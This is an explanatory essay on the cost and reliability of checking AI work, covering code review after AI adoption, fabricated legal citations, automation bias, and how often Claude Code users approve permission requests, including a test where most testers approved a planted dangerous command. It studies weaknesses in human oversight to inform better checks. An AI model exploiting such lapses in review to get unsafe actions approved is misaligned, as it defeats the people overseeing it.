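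The software developer Chris Woodruff summarised a November update in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). He says the update covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026.

| Measure | Change after firms adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
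| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The rise in resolved issues is only borderline significant, and it exceeds the upper limit given in the August version. Better agents may have raised output in the five extra months, or the different sample of firms may have changed the estimate. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code did.

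The labour figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the productivity gain is offset by extra review. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing. With the changes in the table, that becomes about 15.5 hours of coding and 7.2 of review. Pull requests per hour of coding rise by 76 percent. Per hour of coding and review combined, pull requests rise by 50 percent and resolved issues by about 26 percent. The engineer is still more productive, but the gain in resolved issues is about a third of the 76 percent gain that coding time alone would suggest.

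Woodruff published an essay saying that most teams facing large amounts of code end up approving it without real scrutiny, and he read the update the next day. He withdrew the claim because these firms had moved people towards review and their reviewers were commenting more. However, the evidence that review became slower is stronger than the evidence that it became more thorough. Review labour per pull request rose by only about 6 percent, so much of the delay was probably waiting, either for a reviewer to start or for replies during the review. The extra comments may also mean that the code had more problems, which would fit the rise in revisions that Chen and Stratton found.

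The bug figure is somewhat more reassuring than the flat revert rate at He and colleagues' company, because it is a count per developer. If each developer submits more changes and bug reports per developer don't rise, reports per change fall. But a bug report, like a revert, requires someone to notice the problem, and Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages. All of these firms also paid for software to analyse their own engineering, so they may be more careful than most.

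### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference may come from how fast output grew. The firms in Chen and Stratton's sample had to handle about 36 percent more pull requests, and a 43 percent increase in review labour was enough to give each one as much attention as before. The company that He and colleagues studied had to handle more than three times as many. Each reviewer would have had to spend at least twice as long on review to maintain the old level of attention, while management was asking them to produce twice as much code.

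The company also measured success by the number of merged pull requests, so reviewers could improve the figure by approving doubtful changes instead of holding them up. This probably made cursory review more attractive, although a study of one company can't separate the effects of the target and the volume of changes. He and his colleagues advise firms to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and to decide in advance which changes may be merged without a person's approval.

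The studies also measured different things. Chen and Stratton measured how long approval took and how much reviewers commented, while the most striking figures from He and colleagues' company are for how many changes people reviewed at all. Both patterns can occur in the same firm. At He and colleagues' company, the changes that people still read closely took longer to review than before, as they did elsewhere. Some of that increase may be due to selection, because when simple changes skip human review, reviewers are left with the difficult ones.

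It's also possible that the two studies covered firms at different stages. At the single company, approval slowed during 2025 as the volume of changes outgrew what reviewers could handle. It sped up only in 2026, when more changes skipped human review. Chen and Stratton's estimates average over firms where some engineers used AI heavily and others hardly at all, so reviewers at many of those firms may not yet have faced as much pressure. If this explanation is right, the share of changes that people review at those firms should fall as AI writes more of their code. According to Woodruff, 79.1 percent of the firms already have AI review tools, but people still do most of the reviewing. How much a firm loses by relying on those tools depends on how many faults they catch.

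### Why firms can't easily add reviewers

In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. This limits how widely a firm can spread the work. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and its product has 20 parts, with five engineers who understand each part well. If AI doubles the number of changes to the payments system, the five who know it have twice as much to review. The other 95 can read the changes, but they may lack the kind of unwritten knowledge that the programmers in METR's first trial had of their own projects.

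New employees can acquire that knowledge, but it takes time, and they have usually learned by writing and reviewing the code themselves. They do less of both when AI writes most of the code and colleagues approve it without comment. A firm that saves time on review today may therefore have fewer good reviewers in a few years. This is an inference from how programmers learn, and neither study followed developers long enough to test it.

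Firms don't appear to have hired more people to do the extra review so far. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, according to the August version of their paper, so the additional review probably came from people who would otherwise have been coding. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code and tests rarely slows her team any more. Verification, code review and security do, according to a report by the technical publisher O'Reilly.

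Firms that have had accidents may further limit who can approve changes. The Pragmatic Engineer, an industry newsletter, reports that outages caused by AI agents jumped in Amazon's retail business, and that junior engineers there now need a senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes. An engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described a similar rule that another firm adopted after outages. Senior engineers are more likely to spot a fault, but these rules send more work to the smallest group of reviewers. If only two of the five people who know a payments system are senior, those two have to approve all the junior engineers' AI-assisted changes to it.

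The shortage of knowledge may also help explain why the gains at the company in He and colleagues' study were mostly in newer code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Older code tends to have more history that a reviewer or an AI needs to know. But the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, which may suit AI better, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

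### Two paths to 2031

Woodruff also reports a simulation from Chen and Stratton's November update. In their model, if review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent. Over five years, growth averages about 10 percent a year in the first case and 35 percent in the second, which ends with 2.8 times the output of the first.

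The lower path levels off because extra code is of little use without more review. Demirer and colleagues' model of software production also levels off, with extra code alone adding at most 59 percent to the next stage. That limit is close to the lower path's figure partly by chance, since the path describes a whole firm's output in 2031 and the limit describes a single step. Both figures assume that people will remain as hard to replace in the later stages as they have been in recent data. The gap between the two paths is better evidence of how much output depends on review than of how much software anyone will produce.

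The simulation's higher path also doesn't specify how review would speed up. Smaller changes, better tests and tools that help reviewers understand a change would make it faster to check code properly. A firm could also speed up approval by raising the limit below which changes are merged automatically, or by letting one model approve another's work. Woodruff worries that managers who track only the time to approval would see the same improvement either way. At He and colleagues' company, the overall time to finish a pull request recovered in 2026, but changes that people commented on still took longer than before the surge.

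## Work where checking costs as much as doing

Programmers can check AI-written code partly by running it, but in much other work a person has to judge the output by reading it, looking things up or redoing the work. On the GDPval tasks, review took about 27 percent as long as doing the work. If review took as long as the work, even a perfect AI would save no time.

### Why some checks are expensive

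Suppose a shop asks an AI whether customers who received a discount came back more often, and the AI answers that they came back 12 percent more often. The number would look just as reasonable if the AI had counted refunded orders as purchases. To check for this, an analyst has to decide how to treat refunds and recalculate the answer from the data, which is the job the shop hoped to avoid. Reading the AI's code is quicker and catches some mistakes, but an analyst who hasn't examined the data may not know that it contains refunds.

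A legal brief takes a lot of work to check because it makes so many claims. If it cites 30 earlier cases, it makes at least 30 separate claims about what courts have decided, and confirming 29 of them gives little evidence about whether the last is correct.

Some work can't be checked properly until much later. A company that uses AI to choose between job applicants may need a year to learn whether it hired the right person, and it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. It therefore can't easily estimate the AI's success rate or compare it with the break-even rate. Business strategy and basic research often take even longer to check. Managers can judge the reasoning in a strategy paper straight away, but a well-argued plan may still fail.

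A shortage of qualified people can also limit output, even when each check is short. Suppose only one accountant at a firm understands a certain tax treaty, and she can either write four opinions on it a day or check eight. Having her check AI drafts can at most double the firm's checked output, even if every draft is right. If her colleagues use AI to draft twenty a day, twelve of them have to wait or go out unchecked.

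Some checks have to happen before the AI acts, since a firm may never recover a mistaken payment. Holding payments for an hour to compare account numbers with suppliers' records does little harm. But a stock trade may be worthless after an hour's delay, so trading firms let programs act without approval. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms reacted to one large sell order and, within minutes, made US shares very hard to trade.

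### Fabricated citations in court

AI systems sometimes invent the earlier decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on invented material. It listed 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Some of the growth may come from more thorough searching. However, Charlotin mostly includes only cases in which a court found or implied that the material was fabricated, so the total leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

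In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models make this mistake less often. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of GPT-3.5's citations referred to a case that didn't exist or gave the wrong name for a real one. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57 percent for the newest model tested, GPT-5.1 from late 2025. Current models may do better.

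Checking time falls by a smaller percentage than the error rate, because a lawyer has to look up every citation to find the false ones. Suppose it takes 3 minutes to confirm a real case and 20 minutes to establish that a case doesn't exist. A brief with 20 citations would then take about 82 minutes to check at GPT-5.1's error rate and 64 minutes at GPT-4o's. That is 22 percent less checking time for an error rate about 80 percent lower. The lawyer can't safely skip the check at either error rate. If errors are independent, the brief has a 74 percent chance of containing at least one false citation at the higher rate and a 22 percent chance at the lower one.

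Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and less famous ones, which are harder to look up. Confirming that a case exists is easier than checking whether it contains the words the brief quotes and supports the point the brief makes, because someone has to read the decision to check those.

If the person who files a brief doesn't check it, the other side's lawyers, court clerks and judges have to. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that fabricated citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Many of these litigants lack access to the commercial databases that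 lawyers use to check citations.

### Does the duty to check cancel the saving?

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers, because their duty not to mislead the court requires them to verify whatever it produces. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he hypothesizes that any gain in efficiency will come with a correspondingly greater cost of verification. He reasons that as people trust AI more, its mistakes cost clients more and checking becomes more important.

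By the break-even formula, AI saves time when a + v is less than pH. Yuvaraj hypothesises that checking time (v) rises whenever AI gets faster (a falls) or more accurate (p rises), so AI never ends up saving time. But a lawyer can only check so much. Once she reads every cited case and confirms every claim, trusting AI more doesn't add anything to verify. From then on, a faster or more accurate AI does save her time.

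Checking can still use up most of the time the AI saves. In the table's invented example, a brief takes ten hours by hand, and the AI's draft is good enough 80 percent of the time. If the draft fails, the lawyer starts again by hand.

| Hours per brief | By hand | AI draft with 20 citations | AI draft with 30 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the AI | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finding cases | 4 | 0 | 0 |
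| Confirming citations | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reading cases | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Writing or reviewing the argument | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Redoing failed drafts, on average | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Break-even success rate | | 55% | 75% |

The AI saves a quarter of the lawyer's time with 20 citations but only 5 percent with 30, a saving small enough to fit Yuvaraj's description of the value as negligible. The increase in citations that Liu and colleagues measured could therefore produce his result even if no lawyer became more cautious.

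Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply to Yuvaraj, objects that he has no data on how long checking takes and that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' work. If checking a junior's draft would have taken two hours, the brief takes 12 hours without AI, and the break-even rate with 20 citations falls from 55 to 46 percent. Human drafts do need checking. In a contract-drafting test described in LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), human lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the best AI tool. But a commenter on the Slaw post pointed out that traditional research finds real cases, so nobody has to spend time searching for ones that don't exist.

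Experiments with law students have found that AI saves substantial time on legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 were 12 to 32 percent faster, depending on the task, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. The quality of their work improved only slightly. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave students Vincent AI (a tool that retrieves legal sources), OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI. AI World (2026) reports that productivity rose by 38 to 140 percent on five of the six tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

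The students' times include any checking they chose to do, but their mistakes couldn't harm a client or lead to a fine from a judge. A practising lawyer would probably check more and save less time. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) provides a more direct measurement: legal experts took 3 to 4 minutes on average to review an AI's answer to a legal question. If answering from scratch would take ten minutes, the review alone puts the break-even rate at 30 to 40 percent. On this evidence, Yuvaraj's conclusion is too strong for legal work in general, but it could be right for court filings that cite many obscure cases.

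### Screening research papers

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

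ArXiv's moderators mainly decide whether a submission is a genuine research paper on a suitable subject. They don't try to establish whether its results are right. If this screening took five minutes per paper, September's submissions would have needed about 3,400 hours, a month's full-time work for roughly 21 people. If two reviewers each spent five hours on every paper, as in a fairly quick peer review, it would take about 2,500 people working full time.

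The cap suggests that even light screening had become too much work, since arXiv chose to limit the number of papers per author instead of judging more of them. It is a crude filter because it makes a researcher with three good papers hold one back but lets someone else submit two worthless ones. It also doesn't limit how many people submit. Submissions rose to a then-record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

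Experts who check AI research closely may end up doing much of the work themselves. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes 13 authors who used an AI to write a report on climate change. They logged 46.5 hours in the writing tool, or about 3.5 hours each, and went through 104 versions. The AI's draft had 26 references and the finished report had 67, so the authors were adding missing material as well as looking for errors. Finding what a draft leaves out requires much of the knowledge needed to write it.

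### Polished drafts at the office

*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, September 2025) popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but has little substance. It reported a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40% of whom said they had received workslop in the previous month. On average, they estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

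These figures are weak evidence of what checking costs. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and may have blamed AI for ordinary bad work. They also estimated the lost time from memory, and Lijo, citing METR's first trial, argues that self-reports can't replace observed times. The survey had no figure for bad work before AI, so it can't show how much AI added. The $9 million figure also doesn't account for the time senders saved. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford researchers, sells coaching to employers and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

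The survey's explanation is still plausible. Fahn and Li argue that a long, polished document used to be some evidence that its author had put in effort, so readers could often spot weak work from its appearance. With AI, producing a polished document takes little effort, so the reader has to check the substance. Employers also reward people more for the documents they produce than for the errors they catch. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that didn't exist.

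### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy around the difference between two costs. In simplified form, they are

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = checker's pay × time until the truth shows / checker's experience.

A compile error shows up in milliseconds, but it takes years to find out whether an investment in a new company was a good one. Experienced checkers can often predict the result without waiting, but they charge more. If someone with twice the experience charges 2.5 times as much, verification costs 25 percent more.

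A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs no more than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

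Mathematical proofs are in the safe industrial zone. Corporate strategy moves into the runaway risk zone once an AI can cheaply write a persuasive plan. In the model, growth in computing power keeps making more tasks cheap to automate. Automation also removes the junior work through which people gain experience. If people get half as much practice and nothing replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves, and the cost of verification doubles if pay stays the same.

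Firms may use AI in the runaway risk zone because they don't bear the full cost of its mistakes. Suppose an unchecked report causes $1,000 of harm on average, and a check that would prevent it costs $200. Society gains $800 from the check, but a firm that bears only 10 percent of the harm would save $100 by paying $200, so it skips the check. It would start checking if it had to bear more than 20 percent. Competition also discourages checking, because customers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work and may buy whichever is cheaper. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues similarly that attorneys now check AI-written briefs because the penalties for not checking cost more than the checks. However, Charlotin's growing database shows that many filers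 still don't check their briefs.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate these costs from data, so its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. In the model, more computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't directly make human checking cheaper, so the prediction that AI output will grow faster than people's capacity to check it follows almost immediately. If AI tools sped up checking as much as they sped up production, the gap might not grow. The paper considers using AI to check AI, but assumes that the two would miss many of the same errors.

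The assumption that cost is proportional to waiting time is also strong. Catalini and colleagues defend it by arguing that whoever approves a long-term decision remains responsible until the result is known, even if reading the proposal took only an hour. That may be true of a partner in an investment firm, but a manager who approves a marketing plan rarely bears that much risk.

The model also compares each cost with its own threshold, and it leaves the AI's success rate out of the cost to verify. Suppose a job costs $100 by hand, an AI attempt costs $60 and a check costs $60. If the firm would spend up to $100 on checking, the job is in the safe industrial zone. But the attempt and the check together cost $120, so using the AI loses money even if it is always right.

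### Making checks cheaper

The effort needed to check an AI's work also depends on how the AI presents it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024) reports an experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. When an AI highlighted passages, the students finished 30 percent faster with no measured loss of quality. AI-written summaries made no difference. A likely reason is that highlighting takes readers to the original words, while a careful reader has to check a summary against the source.

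*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gives reviewers highlights and citations. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Here the lawsuits were over debts, and reviewers had to check that the creditor's documents supported the ruling. In a randomized trial, people with the tool were faster and more accurate. This is good evidence that links to sources can reduce the work of checking when all the relevant documents are already in the file.

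Links help less if the reader can't open the source. American court decisions are public, but Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query and that free collections have gaps. In Canada, a free public database covers all the country's courts, and one Canadian decision described confirming a case as "a simple search". The cost of the same check can therefore vary by country, regardless of the AI's quality.

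Liu and colleagues also tested automatic citation checkers on excerpts from briefs, many with planted errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 84 percent of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 63 percent, but about one in four of its warnings were false alarms. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings on real briefs, because most contain fewer errors than the test excerpts. A lawyer would still have to investigate each warning and couldn't assume that the remaining citations were right.

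Structured output can separate the parts of a task that are easy to check from those that aren't. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that legal AI should prove the parts of an analysis that follow fixed rules, such as calculating a deadline, and mark each point that required judgment. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) suggests that lawyers divide up a task and use AI only for the parts they can verify. The shop's analyst could ask the AI to list every order it left out and why, which would take minutes to read and might reveal the mistake with refunds. These methods leave a person with less to judge, but someone still has to decide whether the parts together make a sound argument.

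For work whose quality shows only later, Catalini and colleagues propose simulation, mainly to help people practise and become better checkers. A manager could work through hundreds of simulated product launches in the time it takes to see one real launch succeed or fail. The practice would be only as good as the simulation. They also note that the approach has a limit, because an AI could learn the task too from a simulation that reproduced every situation the task involves.

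## Why human checkers miss errors and approve by default

A person who has the time, knowledge and sources to check an AI's work may still approve its mistakes. Attention fades during a long session, people overlook things that rarely appear, and they tend to accept a machine's suggestions. Psychologists measured all three effects long before people began reviewing language model output.

### Fading attention, rare errors and deference

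In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked for research into why radar operators' attention lapsed. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, published in 1948, in which military personnel watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Shorter shifts, breaks and feedback all helped.

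Reading a legal brief is more absorbing than watching a dial, so a reviewer's attention may last longer. But approving hundreds of similar AI-processed invoices in a row is close to Mackworth's task.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Haste explains some of these misses, since people can catch mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer.

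People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An editor who often finds wrong dates in AI drafts may still miss a kind of mistake that turns up once in a thousand drafts.

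*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough for contrary evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that announced important events. Students with the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Some also followed the computer's recommendations when these contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

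In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. People also monitored automation less well when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as most office workers do. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it doesn't give them a reason to doubt a system that is usually right.

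### When a better AI is no safer

Suppose 10 percent of an AI's drafts contain an error and a firm's reviewer catches 90 percent of those drafts. One faulty draft in every 100 then gets through. The firm switches to a better AI that makes errors in only 2 percent of drafts. If the reviewer now catches only half of the faulty drafts, one in every 100 still gets through. The firm spends less time on repairs, but its clients receive just as many mistakes.

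| AI and reviewer | Errors per 100 drafts | Share caught | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, careful reviewer | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Better AI, equally careful reviewer | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Better AI, less careful reviewer | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Better AI, reviewer who approves almost everything | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

The improvement disappears only if the share of errors that the reviewer misses rises by the same factor as the error rate falls, which is five in this example. Rarity alone probably wouldn't have so large an effect. In the 2005 experiment, the miss rate rose from 16 to 30 percent as targets became ten times rarer. If reviewers behaved the same way, an AI that made ten errors per 100 drafts would leave 1.6 after review, and an AI that made one would leave 0.3, about a fifth as many.

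Deference can have a larger effect. Students with a computer's help missed unannounced events at almost 14 times the rate of students without it. So whether a better AI makes the finished work safer may depend mainly on how much its reviewers relax. The reviewer in Lijo's model deliberately checks less as errors get rarer. Real reviewers may do the same without deciding to, and may cut back well past the point where it saves time.

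### Recruiters and radiologists

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less when the AI they work with is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew how well each candidate scored. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI and knew roughly how accurate it was.

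| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of recruiters using it | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent 50 percent longer on each application than those working alone. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about the same time as those working alone, and they followed the AI's advice more often than the 75 percent group did.

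Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a recruiter can spend effort C to be certain of the right decision, which is worth 1. The recruiter makes the effort only if the chance that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal, lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1 and the signal implies a 92 percent chance, the recruiter accepts the candidate without making the effort and is wrong 8 percent of the time. A more precise AI produces more signals that look safe to accept. Combined accuracy is perfect if the AI is useless, because the recruiter always makes the effort, or if the AI never errs, but it is lower in between.

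The experiment gives only weak support to the claim that a worse AI leads to better decisions. The difference between 74 and 75 percent accuracy could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer, though still borderline, on a scale that included the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that recruiters given an AI that was right 85 percent of the time made the right decision 74 percent of the time. For this narrow prediction task, the firm would have done better to use the AI alone.

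In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
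|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed AI was right 70 percent of the time in the set of 40. For that set, these rates imply overall accuracy of about 62 percent for the inexperienced radiologists and 71 percent for the very experienced ones. The inexperienced group would therefore have done worse than the AI alone, and the very experienced group only slightly better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

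Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. With only three readers at each level, the study can't establish that experts are immune to this bias, but it suggests that a checker's experience can matter as much as having a checker at all.

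### Does adding a person improve on the AI?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, when most of the AI under study was not generative. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

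The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better on their own. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One experiment in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

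As AI improves, a human checker may raise accuracy at first, then start to lower it once the AI is better than they are. However, the experiments measured average performance, and a bank might accept slightly worse decisions on average from a reviewer who stops a few disastrous payments.

The same researchers have since built an automated version of their analysis, restricted to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers by October 2026, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

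AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it probably contains few experiments with the latest models. But the shortfall has persisted from older prediction systems to generative AI, which suggests that better models alone won't remove it.

### What people approve in practice

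Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure, like the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company, doesn't prove that nobody was reading the requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how often people catch a dangerous command. The vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous requests that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fading attention and the rarity of dangerous requests could both explain the decline, since the testers in the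 later group had already seen at least 50 requests without a planted danger.

Anthropic published these figures to support a new default that replaces most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check poorly. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage their own files, and people may look harder when it could. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

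Users also reduce the number of permission requests they see. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or turned off requests for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan arrives once, describes what the user will get and is easy to change, whereas a permission request interrupts the work over one technical step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often when something looks unusual, so they too seem to have moved their attention. People who approve permission requests by default may therefore still check carefully at other points.

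### Quotas, time pressure and blame

A quota can encourage reviewers to approve AI decisions even if nobody tells them to. Suppose an insurer expects each reviewer to handle 30 decisions an hour, and overturning one requires ten minutes of written explanation. A reviewer who overturns three spends half the hour writing explanations and has about 67 seconds for each of the other 27 decisions. A reviewer who overturns none has two minutes for each decision, or can finish early.

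The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took even a little extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers with a productivity target be able to override the system without harming their careers. The insurer could do this by excluding overturned decisions from the quota, or by asking for a written reason for a sample of approvals too.

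Fear of blame can make reviewers approve too much or reject too much. Overturning a correct decision is a visible mistake, but a reviewer who approves a wrong one can say that the system recommended it. If managers instead hold reviewers responsible for everything they approve, reviewers have a reason to check more carefully, but also to reject sound work when in doubt. Holding them responsible also won't help if they have only 67 seconds to understand a complicated claim.

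Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. If the law places most of the blame on the checker, a company has less reason to make the check workable.

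### Does required oversight legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Requiring oversight may then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

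For example, suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly accuses some claimants of fraud. When critics object, the agency replies that an official reviews every accusation. If the official approves nearly all of them, the review changes few outcomes but makes the software easier to defend. Green would require the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that its proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review.

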